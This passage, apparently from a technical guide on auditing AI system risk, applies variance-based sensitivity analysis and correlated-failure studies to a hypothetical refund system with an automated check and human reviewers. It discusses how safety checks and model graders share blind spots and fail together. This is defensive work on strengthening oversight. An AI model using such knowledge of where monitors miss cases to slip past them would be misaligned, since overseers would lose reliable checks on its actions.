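The refund system's formula adds two parts, the reviewed path (P × F × H) and the connector (D). If the risk measure is the expected value, their contributions are their means, 4 and 1. If it is the standard deviation, each part's contribution is its *covariance* with the total, R, divided by the standard deviation of R. Covariance is the average product of two quantities' differences from their means, so it is large when they tend to be high together. If the parts are independent, each one's covariance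 with R equals its own variance.

To find the variance of the path, the auditor adds 1 to each of its three squared ratios and multiplies the results, which is valid because the rates are independent:

- The path's squared ratio is 1.25 × 2 × 1.5 − 1 = 2.75, and its variance is 2.75 × 4² = 44.
- The connector's squared ratio is 4, and its variance is 4 × 1² = 4.
- The variance of R is 44 + 4 = 48, and its standard deviation is about 6.93.

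The path therefore accounts for 44/48, or 91.7%, of the variance and the connector for 8.3%, compared with 80% and 20% of the mean. The connector's share of the variance is smaller, even though its rate is more uncertain relative to its mean, because variance grows with the square of the mean and the path's mean is four times as large.

The small-change procedure gives the same split. Increasing the path's harm by 1% raises the standard deviation of R by 0.0635, and increasing the connector's by 1% raises it by 0.0058. These add up to 0.0693, which is 1% of the total standard deviation of 6.93. Removing each part entirely works less well because it leaves about a quarter of the total unassigned. The standard deviation falls by 4.93 without the path and by 0.29 without the connector. Tasche shows that, for a broad class of risk measures, such with-and-without contributions never add up to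 more than the total.

*Some properties of Euler capital allocation* (2024), a more recent treatment of the method, describes apparent agreement that capital should be allocated this way. Tasche gives an economic reason for it. If a part earns more relative to its Euler contribution than the whole portfolio earns relative to its risk, slightly expanding that part improves the portfolio's return on risk. For smooth risk measures, no other definition of a contribution guarantees this. He also cites critics who consider the method incompatible with the decentralised way large financial institutions manage risk, or who think insurers don't need to allocate capital at all.

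The economic argument is about how much of each part to hold, so it would suit an operator deciding how much traffic to send through the connector better than an auditor deciding whether to examine it. Euler allocation also can't divide the path's harm among the model, the check and the reviewer, because their rates multiply. Raising all three rates by 1% increases the path's harm by about 3%, so each component's contribution to the mean would be the path's full 4. Adding the connector's 1 gives a total of 13 instead of 5, the same 260% as before. For factors that don't add, Tasche suggests a more general measure. For the standard deviation, this measure becomes the fraction of variance that a factor explains, which is its first-order index.

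### Shares of the worst cases

An operator may care less about the average loss than about how large the loss could plausibly get. Analysts can measure this with *expected shortfall*, the average loss in the worst 5% (or another chosen percentage) of cases. Each component's Euler contribution is its own average loss in those cases.

In the worst 5% of rate combinations for the refund system, R exceeds roughly 15 events per million tasks and averages about 27. The path contributes around 24 of that and the connector 3, so their shares are about 89% and 11%, close to their shares of the variance.

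The difference can be much greater if a component is usually harmless but occasionally disastrous. Suppose one component always causes 4 events per million tasks, while another has a 99% chance of causing none and a 1% chance of causing 100. The shares of the mean are again 80% and 20%. But in the worst 1% of cases, the second component causes 100 of the 104 events, or 96%. If a single disaster could close the business, this share is more useful than the share of the mean.

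Worst-case shares are harder to estimate because they depend on very few cases. If an auditor simulates 10,000 combinations of rates, only 100 of them fall in the worst 1%. Tasche cites research that found estimates of these shares very volatile.

### Choosing what to fix and what to study

Share of risk is the right criterion for deciding what to repair, because a component's share is the most risk that repairing it could remove. Even a perfect connector would prevent only 1 event per million tasks, whereas halving the check's miss rate would prevent 2. Few components can be made perfect, so Rausand also describes a "credible improvement potential", which is calculated from an achievable reliability instead of a perfect one. Components with equal shares of risk can differ in how much they could realistically improve and in what the improvement would cost. The operator should recalculate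 the shares after each repair. Halving the check's miss rate, for example, would reduce R to 3 and raise the connector's share from 20% to 33%.

The same criterion can mislead someone deciding what to study. If an audit established that P is exactly 200, the model's share would still be 0.8.

Haugen and Rausand recommend starting with rough estimates, calculating Birnbaum's measure, and spending most of the time on better data for the events that score highest. This is a good way to rule components out, as long as the scores are in comparable units. If even a large change in a rate would barely affect R, collecting precise data on it is a waste of time. But a high score is no reason to study a rate that is already well known. Borgonovo, Apostolakis and colleagues (2003) treated importance to risk and importance to uncertainty separately and compared them for a major loss-of-coolant accident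 in a test reactor. They concluded that the uncertainty analysis has to use the underlying parameters, such as failure rates, because the uncertainties about separate events in the model can be linked.

Importance measures also don't show whether an event could change a decision, as *Deciding with Thresholds* (Borgonovo and Cillo, 2017) points out. The paper uses the value of information for that. The share of variance is closer to what an auditor needs, because it would fall if an audit narrowed the estimates. But so far the 91.7% share is for the reviewed path as a whole, so it doesn't tell the auditor whether to examine the model, the check or the reviewer.

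## Each component's share of the uncertainty when components are independent

Of the 48 units of variance in R, 44 come from the reviewed path. To divide these among the model, the check and the reviewer, statisticians calculate how much the variance of R would fall, on average, if someone learned one component's failure rate exactly, as a deep audit attempts to do. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) gives a similar reason for modelling AI risk, which is to find the largest sources of uncertainty and direct further evaluations to them.

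The standard method requires the rates to be independent, meaning that learning one gives the auditor no information about the others. We assume the refund system's rates are independent.

### What learning one rate would achieve

Suppose an auditor learns F, the automated check's miss rate. The expected value of R given F, or E[R | F], is then 200 × F × 0.20 + 1 = 40F + 1. Before the audit, this quantity is uncertain because F is. The distance between R and its overall mean has two parts:

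R − E[R] = (R − E[R | F]) + (E[R | F] − E[R])

To get the variance, square both sides and take the average. The product of the two brackets averages zero, because for any given F the first bracket averages zero. This leaves the *law of total variance*:

**Var(R) = E[Var(R | F)] + Var(E[R | F])**

The first term is the variance that would remain, on average, after the auditor learned F. The second is the expected fall in variance. Since E[R | F] is 40F + 1 and the variance of F is 0.01, the expected fall is 40² × 0.01 = 16, so an average of 32 of the original 48 would remain.

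This is only an average, and a particular audit can do better or worse. For a known F, the variance of R is 1,400F² + 4. If the audit finds that F is 0.10, the variance drops to 18. If it finds that F is 0.28, the variance rises to about 114, because more harmful proposals reach the reviewer, whose miss rate is still uncertain. The audit increases the variance if F is above 0.18, which has about a one in seven chance of being true. Such an audit would still be worth having. At F = 0.28, for example, it would show that the expected harm is about 12 events per million tasks instead of 5.

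The *first-order index* of a component is the expected fall as a fraction of the total variance. For a component with rate Xᵢ:

**Sᵢ = Var(E[R | Xᵢ]) / Var(R)**

For the check, this is 16/48, or 33.3%. Few audits establish a rate exactly, so the index is an upper limit on the share of R's variance that auditing one component can be expected to remove. If an audit's evidence explained half the variance of F, the expected fall in the variance of R would be 8 instead of 16.

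### Variance that belongs to combinations

The same calculation gives an expected fall of 4 for P, 8 for H and 4 for D. With the 16 for F, these add up to 32, which leaves a third of the variance unexplained. That third comes from *interactions*, which arise here because the three rates on the path are multiplied together.

Take F and H. If the auditor learned both, the expected value of R would be 200 × F × H + 1, which has a variance of 32. F alone explains 16 and H alone explains 8. The remaining 8 belongs to the pair. Repeating this subtraction for every combination of components splits the whole variance into separate terms:

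Var(R) = Σ Vᵢ + Σ Vᵢⱼ + Σ Vᵢⱼₖ + …

The first sum covers single components, the second covers pairs, and so on. When the rates are independent, no term is negative and no terms overlap.

For a product of rates, the shares are quicker to calculate. The squared ratio of standard deviation to mean for the whole path was 1.25 × 2 × 1.5 − 1, or (1 + 0.25)(1 + 1)(1 + 0.5) − 1. Expanding this gives 0.25, 1 and 0.5 for the single components, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.5 for the pairs, and 0.125 for all three together. Multiplying each term by 16, the square of the path's mean, gives the variance from that component or combination.

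| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| P alone | 4 | 8.3% |
| F alone | 16 | 33.3% |
| H alone | 8 | 16.7% |
| D alone | 4 | 8.3% |
| P and F together | 4 | 8.3% |
| P and H together | 2 | 4.2% |
| F and H together | 8 | 16.7% |
| P, F and H together | 2 | 4.2% |
| **Total** | **48** | **100%** |

The connector has no interactions because its harm simply adds to that of the path.

The *total index* includes every term in which a component appears. It is the fraction of the variance that would remain, on average, if everything except that component became known:

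**Tᵢ = E[Var(R | all rates except Xᵢ)] / Var(R)**

For F, the terms add up to 16 + 4 + 8 + 2 = 30, so the total index is 30/48, or 62.5%. Statisticians call both measures *Sobol indices*, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol.

| Component | Share of the system by size | Share of risk | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, model | 90% | 80% | 8.3% | 25% |
| F, automated check | 5% | 80% | 33.3% | 62.5% |
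| H, human reviewer | 2% | 80% | 16.7% | 41.7% |
| D, tool connector | 3% | 20% | 8.3% | 8.3% |

The three components on the path no longer tie. The model makes up 90% of the system, but its first-order index is a quarter of that of the check, because people already know the model's failure rate much better than the check's. *Linking Models and Experiments, Volume 2* reports a similar result for a loaded beam. The calculated bending was highly sensitive to one input, but that input contributed almost nothing to the uncertainty because engineers had plenty of data on it.

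The total indices add up to 137.5% because each interaction counts once for every component in it, so they can't serve as shares of a budget. Shapley effects add up to 100% because they split each interaction among its components.

Total indices are better than first-order indices for deciding which components to leave out. Suppose two services each run either version 1 or version 2 of a data format, with equal probability, and harm occurs only if the versions differ. Learning one service's version leaves the chance of a mismatch at 50%, so both first-order indices are zero. Both total indices are 100%, because the outcome stays completely uncertain if either version is unknown. An auditor who dropped every component with a low first-order index would drop both services. If a component's total index is zero, learning its rate would not reduce the variance, whatever else the auditor knew.

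Interactions tend to matter more when the inputs are more uncertain. *A New Uncertainty Importance Measure* (Borgonovo, 2012) analysed a fault tree with seven uncertain rates. The first-order indices added up to 94% when each rate had an error factor of 2, but only 57% when the error factor was 6. Estimates for new AI systems are often closer to the second case, so an auditor who calculated only first-order indices could miss much of the uncertainty.

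### Two audits can achieve more than their sum

An auditor with time for two audits needs the expected fall in variance from learning both rates. This is a *group index*, which has the same formula as a first-order index but with several components in place of one:

**S(group) = Var(E[R | all rates in the group]) / Var(R)**

Some papers, including *FORM-based global reliability sensitivity analysis of systems with multiple failure modes* (2024), call a group's index *closed* because it includes the interactions inside the group.

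For the check and the reviewer, the group index is (16 + 8 + 8) / 48, or 66.7%. Their separate first-order indices add up to 50%. The other 16.7% is variance that comes from their interaction, and on average it remains until the auditor has learned both rates. The two audits are therefore complements. Auditing the reviewer would remove an expected 8 units of variance if done first, but 16 if done after the check.

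Earlier audits can also break ties between components. The model and the connector have the same first-order index, 8.3%. But once the auditor knows F, learning P would remove another 8 units on average, while learning D would remove only 4. Once the auditor knows both F and H, the figures are 12 and 4. An auditor planning several audits should therefore recalculate after each choice instead of working down the original list.

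### Redrawing a component's boundary changes its rank

Suppose the automated check consists of two filters in a row, which the inventory lists separately. F is then the product of their miss rates, F₁ and F₂. If these are independent and equally uncertain, each must have a squared ratio of √2 − 1, or about 0.414, because one plus the squared ratio is 2 for the whole check, and 1.414 × 1.414 = 2.

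Each filter then has a first-order index of 0.414 × 16 / 48, or 13.8%. The reviewer's is still 16.7%, so the reviewer moves to the top of the list even though the system hasn't changed. Total indices also put the reviewer first, with 41.7% against 36.6% for each filter. Shares of risk have the opposite problem, because splitting the check makes it count twice.

The two filters together still have a group index of 33.3%. *Sensitivity indices for independent groups of variables* (2018) also treats each independent group as a single input, so the indices depend on how the analyst groups the inputs but not on how many inputs each group contains.

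The auditor should set component boundaries by what one audit can cover, even if the engineers' diagram divides the system differently. If the same experts, with the same access, could examine both filters in one audit, the auditor should group them and use 33.3%. If a different company makes each filter and each would need its own audit, the auditor should use 13.8% for one of those audits. The same rule prevents the opposite trick of merging the check and the reviewer into a single component called "oversight", which would have a share of 66.7% but would still take two very different audits.

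### Estimating the indices by simulation

For the refund system, an auditor can do all this by hand. Larger formulas and less convenient distributions call for *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which a computer draws random values for the rates and calculates R many times. The usual scheme uses paired samples:

1. Draw N random combinations of rates and put them in a table, A, with one row for each combination and one column for each component.
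2. Draw another N combinations and put them in a second table, B.
3. For each component, make a copy of A and replace that component's column with the one from B.
4. Calculate R for every row of every table.

With d components there are d + 2 tables, so the scheme takes N(d + 2) calculations. For the refund system, 10,000 rows per table would require 60,000 calculations, which is trivial for a formula this simple.

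To estimate the total index of F, the auditor compares each row of A with the same row of the copy whose F column came from B. The two rows differ only in F, so any difference in R comes from F. Suppose a row of A has the mean rates, giving R = 5, and the copy has F = 0.30 instead of 0.10, giving R = 13. Half the squared difference is 8² / 2 = 32. Over many rows the average approaches 30, the variance that F would leave if everything else were known. *Saltelli Algorithm* gives the general formula, which it credits to Jansen:

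E[Var(R | all rates except Xᵢ)] ≈ (1 / 2N) Σ [R(row j of A) − R(row j of the copy)]²

To estimate the first-order index, the auditor compares the copy with B instead. Matching rows share only F, so if R tends to be high in both or low in both, F must be the reason. The covariance between the two sets of results estimates the 16 units of variance that F explains by itself.

*Variance-based sensitivity analysis* (Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues, 2020) found that this two-table design outperformed designs with more tables. It also found that concentrating calculations on the most important inputs could improve the estimates.

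The paired scheme needs specially constructed samples and independent inputs, so analysts can't apply it directly to an existing set of results. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), a review of work on valuing investment options, cites several workarounds. In a recent rank-based alternative, the analyst sorts an ordinary sample by one input, then compares R in neighbouring rows, which have nearly the same value of that input but unrelated values of the others. According to *Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026), this method can estimate all the first-order indices from one sample of n results, whereas the paired scheme needs n(d + 1), or 5n with four components.

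### When each run is expensive

So many runs are practical only if each one is quick. If the auditor has no formula and must replay customer requests through the whole system for each combination of settings, 60,000 runs may take too long.

*Morris screening* takes less computation. *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments* (Morris, 1991) introduced it for models with many inputs. The analyst starts from a random combination of inputs and changes one input at a time, dividing the change in output by the size of the step to get that input's effect. After changing every input once, the analyst starts again from another random combination. An input matters if its effects have a large average absolute size. Without absolute values, rises and falls could cancel out. If an input's effects also vary a lot between starting points, it interacts with other inputs or its effect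 is nonlinear.

Each round takes d + 1 runs, as pyDOE3's *Sampling Designs* notes, and 4 to 10 rounds are typical. For a system with 20 components, 10 rounds would take 210 runs, whereas the paired scheme would take 22,000 even with tables of only 1,000 rows. The results are only good enough to discard unimportant components, and don't measure the share of the variance that each remaining component explains.

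Analysts can also test components separately and combine the results. Amaral, Allaire and colleagues did this in *A Decomposition-Based Uncertainty Quantification Approach for Environmental Impacts of Aviation Technology* with two programs, one that designs an aircraft and one that estimates its fuel consumption. A single run of the whole system took about 3 minutes, so with 27 uncertain inputs, the paired scheme would take about 60 days on one computer even with 1,000 rows per table.

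They ran each program separately. The second program needed 100 inputs from the first. They didn't yet know the real distribution of those inputs, so they ran the second program on a deliberately wide guess. Once they had the first program's results, they gave more weight to the runs of the second program whose inputs resembled the real ones. To make this manageable, they matched only the 15 inputs that mattered most. The resulting first-order indices agreed closely with those from simulating the whole system at once.

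This could suit an AI system whose parts belong to different companies. The supplier of the refund system's check could test it on a broad sample of harmful proposals, and the operator could test its reviewers on another. An auditor could then reweight both sets of results to match the proposals that reach each stage. But reweighting can't make up for a kind of proposal that nobody tested, so the samples must include every kind the model might produce. The demonstration covered a system in which information flows only one way. If the model learned from the reviewers' decisions, the auditor would need a more complicated method.

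### Is variance the right thing to divide?

Variance depends on squared distances from the mean, so rare extreme values can dominate it. On the reviewed path, the worst 1% of rate combinations account for about 58% of the variance. Simulation estimates can therefore be unstable, as they can for worst-case shares. The indices also depend heavily on the upper tails of the distributions for P, F and H, where auditors usually have the least evidence.

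Borgonovo argues that variance fully describes uncertainty only in special cases, such as when the output follows a bell curve. R does not follow a bell curve and is far from symmetrical. Risk analysts have long known about this problem. Iman and Hora (1990), in *A Robust Measure of Uncertainty Importance*, compared three measures for fault trees, based on the variance of the top event's frequency, the variance of its logarithm, and shifts in its quantiles (such as the median or the 95th percentile), and found advantages and disadvantages in each.

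On a *logarithmic scale*, a rise in R from 1 to 2 counts as much as a rise from 10 to 20, so extreme values have less influence. The scale also turns multiplication into addition, so interactions along the reviewed path disappear. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses logarithms for this reason when it divides the increase in harm among risk factors that multiply.

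Another option is to analyse an event, such as R exceeding a limit at which the operator would shut the system down. The auditor replaces R with a variable that is 1 if R passes the limit t and 0 if it doesn't. The first-order index becomes:

Sᵢ = Var(Pr(R > t | Xᵢ)) / (p(1 − p)), where p = Pr(R > t)

In the refund system, R has about a 5% chance of exceeding 15 events per million tasks. The table compares the first-order indices on the three scales. The last two columns are approximate.

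| Component | R | Logarithm of R | Whether R exceeds 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, model | 8.3% | 13% | 4% |
| F, automated check | 33.3% | 42% | 20% |
| H, human reviewer | 16.7% | 24% | 9% |
| D, tool connector | 8.3% | 15% | 7% |
| Interactions | 33.3% | 6% | 60% |

The check ranks first and the reviewer second on every scale, so the choice of scale wouldn't affect the first two audits. It does affect the order of the model and the connector. The model has a higher total index than the connector on the ordinary scale (25% against 8.3%), but a lower one on the logarithmic scale (about 15% against 20%). This is because harm through the connector can make up most of R when few harmful proposals get through review, and the logarithmic scale gives these low values of R more weight.

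If each harmful event is about equally bad for the operator, the auditor should use the ordinary scale, because a rise in R from 10 to 20 is ten times as bad as a rise from 1 to 2. A logarithmic scale is better if the aim is to estimate R to within a factor of two. The auditor should choose the scale before seeing the ranking, because results from one scale don't always carry over to the other. *Global Uncertainty-Sensitivity Analysis on Mechanistic Kinetic Models* (2019), a study of how nanoparticles form, warns of this after finding that taking logarithms made the total indices almost equal to the first-order ones. An input that works mainly through interactions can then look less important than it is.

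The event-based indices suit an operator with a firm limit, but they have drawbacks. An R of 16 and an R of 160 count the same, and a different limit would give different shares. Interactions also tend to dominate. In the refund system, R usually passes 15 only when several rates are high together, so learning any one rate helps fairly little in predicting whether it will. *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (2012) found a more extreme case in a standard test function, where all three first-order indices were small and all three total indices were high. The indices also take a lot of computation to estimate. *Simultaneous estimation of complementary moment independent sensitivity measures for reliability analysis* (2019) notes that even advanced sampling methods need many simulations.

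An auditor may also want to know what makes a bad outcome worse once R has passed the limit. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) distinguishes this "conditional" analysis from "target" analysis, which concerns whether R passes the limit. The two analyses can rank components differently, because one component might often push R slightly over the limit while another rarely does so but pushes R far over when it does.

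### Measuring the change in the whole distribution

Borgonovo proposed a measure that doesn't depend on variance or on a chosen limit. Imagine plotting the probability distribution of R before the auditor learns a component's rate, then again afterwards. The more the curves differ, the more the auditor has learned. Borgonovo's *delta* is half the area between the two curves, averaged over the values that the rate might have:

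δᵢ = ½ E[ ∫ |f(r) − f(r | Xᵢ)| dr ]

Here f(r) is the original curve and f(r | Xᵢ) is the curve after learning the rate. Delta is 0 if R is independent of the rate, and 1 for all the rates together. It is the same on ordinary and logarithmic scales, and its definition doesn't require the rates to be independent.

In Borgonovo's seven-rate fault tree, delta and the variance measures agreed on the four least important rates but disagreed about the most important one. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* found that four risk factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty, but it measured this with delta, so their shares of the variance may not have been equal.

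Skewed distributions can cause this kind of disagreement. *A new moment-independent uncertainty importance measure based on cumulative residual entropy* (2024) gives an example from the lifetime of mechanical bearings. One input had a higher first-order index than another (47% against 39%) but a lower delta (0.23 against 0.27). Three other measures of change in the whole distribution also ranked the second input highest.

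Abrupt rules can also make sensitivity measures disagree. *Comparison of global sensitivity analysis methods for a fire spread model* (Chen and Li, 2024) examines a formula for the spread of forest fires that changes when the wind passes 5 kilometres per hour. When the wind was likely to be near that speed, four measures, including Sobol indices and delta, ranked the inputs differently. AI systems often have similar cutoffs, such as a refund amount above which a person must approve the payment. Chen and Li recommend choosing the measure to suit the purpose of the analysis.

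The first-order index is useful for planning audits because it is the expected fall in variance from a perfect audit, while a delta of 0.27 can't be interpreted this directly. It makes sense to rank components by the first-order index and use delta as a check, especially on components that the ranking would leave unaudited. If a component's delta is also close to zero, the auditor has a much better reason to skip it.

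## Finding out whether components depend on each other

So far, we have treated the four failure rates in the running example as unrelated. In a real AI system, an automated check may use the same base model as the component it checks, and whoever tests the two may use the same examples for both. Such links can make a system much more dangerous than its separate failure rates suggest. Dung and Mai (2025) give an extreme case in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If ten safeguards fail independently, each 10% of the time, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail on the same occasions, they fail together 10% of the time, so nine of them add no protection.

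### Dependent failures and dependent estimates

Components have *dependent failures* if they fail on the same cases more often than their separate failure rates predict. A well-forged receipt, for example, might fool both the automated check and the human reviewer. This dependence is a property of the system, so it would remain even if the auditor knew every failure rate exactly.

*Dependent estimates* are a property of the auditor's knowledge. Suppose the auditor estimated both miss rates from the same artificial frauds. If those frauds are easier to spot than real ones, both estimates are too low, so evidence that one is too low is a reason to raise the other. This is true even if the reviewer is no more likely than usual to miss a fraud that the check has missed.

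The two problems affect the formula R = P × F × H + D differently. Dependent failures change the correct value of H, which is the share of harmful proposals missed by the check that the reviewer also misses. If that share were 60% instead of 20%, R would be 13 instead of 5. Dependence can also lower R. If reviewers were especially good at spotting what the check overlooks, the correct H might be 5%, and R would be 2.

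Dependent estimates leave the formula and the average rates alone, but they change the average of a product:

E[F × H] = E[F] × E[H] + Cov(F, H)

Apostolakis and Kaplan pointed out in 1981 that squaring the mean failure probability of two identical parts underestimates the risk that both fail when that probability is uncertain. Suppose each part fails with probability q, and an accident happens only when both fail. If they fail independently for any given q, the probability of an accident is q². But the analyst doesn't know q, so the correct estimate is the mean of q², which exceeds the square of the mean by the variance of q. For example, if q is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.19, its mean is 0.10 and the square of the mean is 0.01. The mean of q² is (0.0001 + 0.0361) / 2 = 0.0181, so squaring the mean underestimates the risk by almost half.

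Nuclear engineers call this the *state-of-knowledge correlation*. They usually estimate the failure rate of one pump from experience with all similar pumps. According to guidance from EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, the analyst should therefore draw a single rate in each round of a simulation and use it for every pump of that type. Drawing a separate rate for each pump makes both the mean and the spread of the total risk too low.

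EPRI also gives rules of thumb for when this matters. If two parts must both fail and the error factor is 3, the effect on total risk stays below 10% as long as combinations involving such parts account for less than about 18% of the risk. With an error factor of 10, the limit is about 2%. EPRI found that the effect was under 10% in several nuclear plant models, but it can be large for particular accidents, such as two valves rupturing together. The refund system is far over both limits, because 80% of its expected harm comes from cases that both the check and the reviewer miss.

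### What components share

The same cause often makes both failures and estimates dependent. The table lists some common causes in AI systems, with possible effects on the refund system.

| What the components share | Effect on failures | Effect on estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | A check and a tool that helps reviewers overlook the same kind of fraud | A newly found weakness in the model raises both estimates |
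| Training data | Several components learn from the same gaps and wrong labels | Public test questions in the training data make every component look better than it is |
| Specification | Engineers and reviewers misread an ambiguous refund policy in the same way | Test cases written from that policy contain the same mistake |
| Vendor | One faulty update disables several safeguards at once | The auditor relies on one company's test reports for all of them |
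| Evaluator | Developers tune several components to satisfy a grader with a blind spot | The grader overlooks the same errors in each component |

Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, make a similar distinction. They measure whether two models make errors on the same inputs, and separately whether two models adapted from the same base model tend to both do well or both do badly overall, even on different tasks. When they trained several kinds of model on the same California house prices, the errors of three quite different methods correlated strongly. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because if the data omit something that makes a house expensive, every model will tend to underestimate its price.

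### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Software engineers studied dependent failures long before language models existed. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately. A system then runs all the versions and accepts the majority's answer. If the versions fail independently, the majority should almost never be wrong.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, working alone from the same specification, wrote 27 programs that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Every program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program.

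Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases. To predict how often failures would coincide if they were independent, Knight and Leveson multiplied the success rates to get the chance that no program fails on a given case, calculated the chance that exactly one fails, and subtracted both from 1. This gives about 126 cases in a million with two or more failures, but there were 1,255. In two of them, eight programs failed at once.

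Using two universities didn't prevent this. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault affected programs from both. Many of these faults were subtle errors in geometry. For example, more than one programmer forgot one of the two angles, 0 and 180 degrees, at which three points lie on a straight line. One program failed 231 times because of this and another failed 37 times, but the first failed on every case where the second did.

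Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make the same mistakes there. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works, and they warned that the result might not extend to other programs. The experiment was controversial enough that they later published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded in a follow-up that minor differences in the programmers' working environment probably wouldn't reduce shared faults much.

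*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents in place of the students. It used 69 combinations of coding agent, underlying model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Of these, 27 never failed in a million further cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with the 115.36 expected if they failed independently.

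Many agents made the same mistake. The task required the smallest circle that contains three points, but their programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Changing the programming language often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs had failures, 81 failed on exactly the same cases. Knight and Leveson had believed their specification was unambiguous, but Ron and colleagues found that it left open how to compare certain angles, which caused errors in some programs.

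Voting still reduced the mean number of failures, from 387.44 for single programs to 130.99 across every possible group of three that Ron and colleagues tried. The means make the benefit look more general than it was, because one program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures. The median was zero both with and without voting. Majority voting can overrule one bad program, but it can't correct a mistake that two of the three share, and the worst groups still failed 419 times. An auditor should therefore expect a second safeguard to help, but by less than they would calculate by multiplying the two failure rates.

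### Language models that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of over 350 models. On Helm, a leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choices among the wrong answers would have agreed 33% of the time. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

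Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. But accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and architecture. An operator who replaces a weak check with a better one from another company may therefore miss fewer cases in total, but the rest of the system could also get a larger fraction of those missed cases wrong.

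The 60% figure is the chance that two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. An auditor can't put it directly into a risk formula, which requires the chance that the second model is wrong when the first is. A check that only blocks or allows a proposal has one way to miss a harmful one, so two such checks always agree when both miss. Random choice is also a low baseline, because some wrong answers seem plausible to everybody.

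Kim and colleagues also tested models as graders. A grader tended to overstate the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. If an auditor used one model to grade both the check and the reviewers, the measured miss rates for both could be too low.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often models are wrong together. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. On 1,000 items, all nine models were wrong 51 times, when independence predicted less than one such case. To summarise this, Kohli used a formula for the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as k related ones:

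Effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here φ is the average correlation between two models' errors, which is 1 if they err on exactly the same items and 0 if their errors are unrelated. With nine models (k = 9) and φ = 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Its majority was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model at 71.8%. A majority of nine independent models with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

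In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten model judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and varying the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate their shared errors. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), two model-based checks each missed 10.5% of cases. Both missed the same 5.2% of cases, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent.

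Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict from ordinary text which models are likely to fail together. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and compressed them with a program like those that make zip files. If two answers compressed together take up little more space than one does alone, they share many patterns. Tieman and Markou repeated the comparison with the characters shuffled, to remove similarities due only to how often each character appears.

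They then gave the models questions from ten unrelated benchmarks and counted shared wrong answers. Because some wrong answers are tempting to many models, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often each pair would agree by chance. The more a pair's text differed, the fewer wrong answers they shared (rank correlation −0.216, 95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), after adjusting for the models' ability and how similar their answers were in meaning. Similarity in meaning didn't predict shared mistakes after adjusting only for ability.

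The link had the same direction on all ten benchmarks, but it was weak. Shared mistakes beyond those expected by chance were about half as common among the most different pairs as among the most similar. The study didn't test whether choosing dissimilar models makes a system safer. The measure could help an auditor with many models decide which pairs to test first, but it can't replace a test of the actual components.

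### Testing components on the same cases

To test for dependent failures, the auditor runs both components on the same harmful cases and counts how often both miss the same one. In normal operation the refund system's reviewers never see what the check blocks, so the auditor has to put some of those blocked cases into their queue, with payments disabled.

Suppose the auditor tries 1,000 harmful proposals. The check misses 100, the reviewers miss 200, and both miss 60. If the failures were independent, we would expect only about 20 joint misses (10% × 20% × 1,000), so they are clearly dependent.

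One possible reason is that some cases are hard for everyone. To allow for this, the auditor sorts the cases by difficulty and makes a separate prediction for each group:

| Cases | Number | Check misses | Reviewers miss | Both miss, predicted | Both miss, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 800 | 20 | 100 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Hard | 200 | 80 | 100 | 40 | 56 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 200 | 42.5 | 60 |

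For the hard cases, the check misses 40% and the reviewers miss 50%. If these misses were independent, both would miss 20%, or 40 cases. Adding the predictions for all groups gives 42.5 joint misses. Shared difficulty therefore explains 22.5 of the 40 joint misses above the original prediction, leaving 17.5 unexplained. These could be due to a shared base model or to differences in difficulty within each group.

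The auditor needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the two components' own errors, or the argument becomes circular. Kohli used how much the 100 people who labelled each item disagreed. He then shuffled each model's errors among items of similar difficulty, which kept its error rates the same but broke any other connection with the other models' errors. The average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060, and none of 10,000 shuffles came close to the original figure. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy when items were grouped into three levels of difficulty, and 13.5% when they were grouped into ten. The true share could be larger, because disagreement among people may not reflect how difficult an item is for a model.

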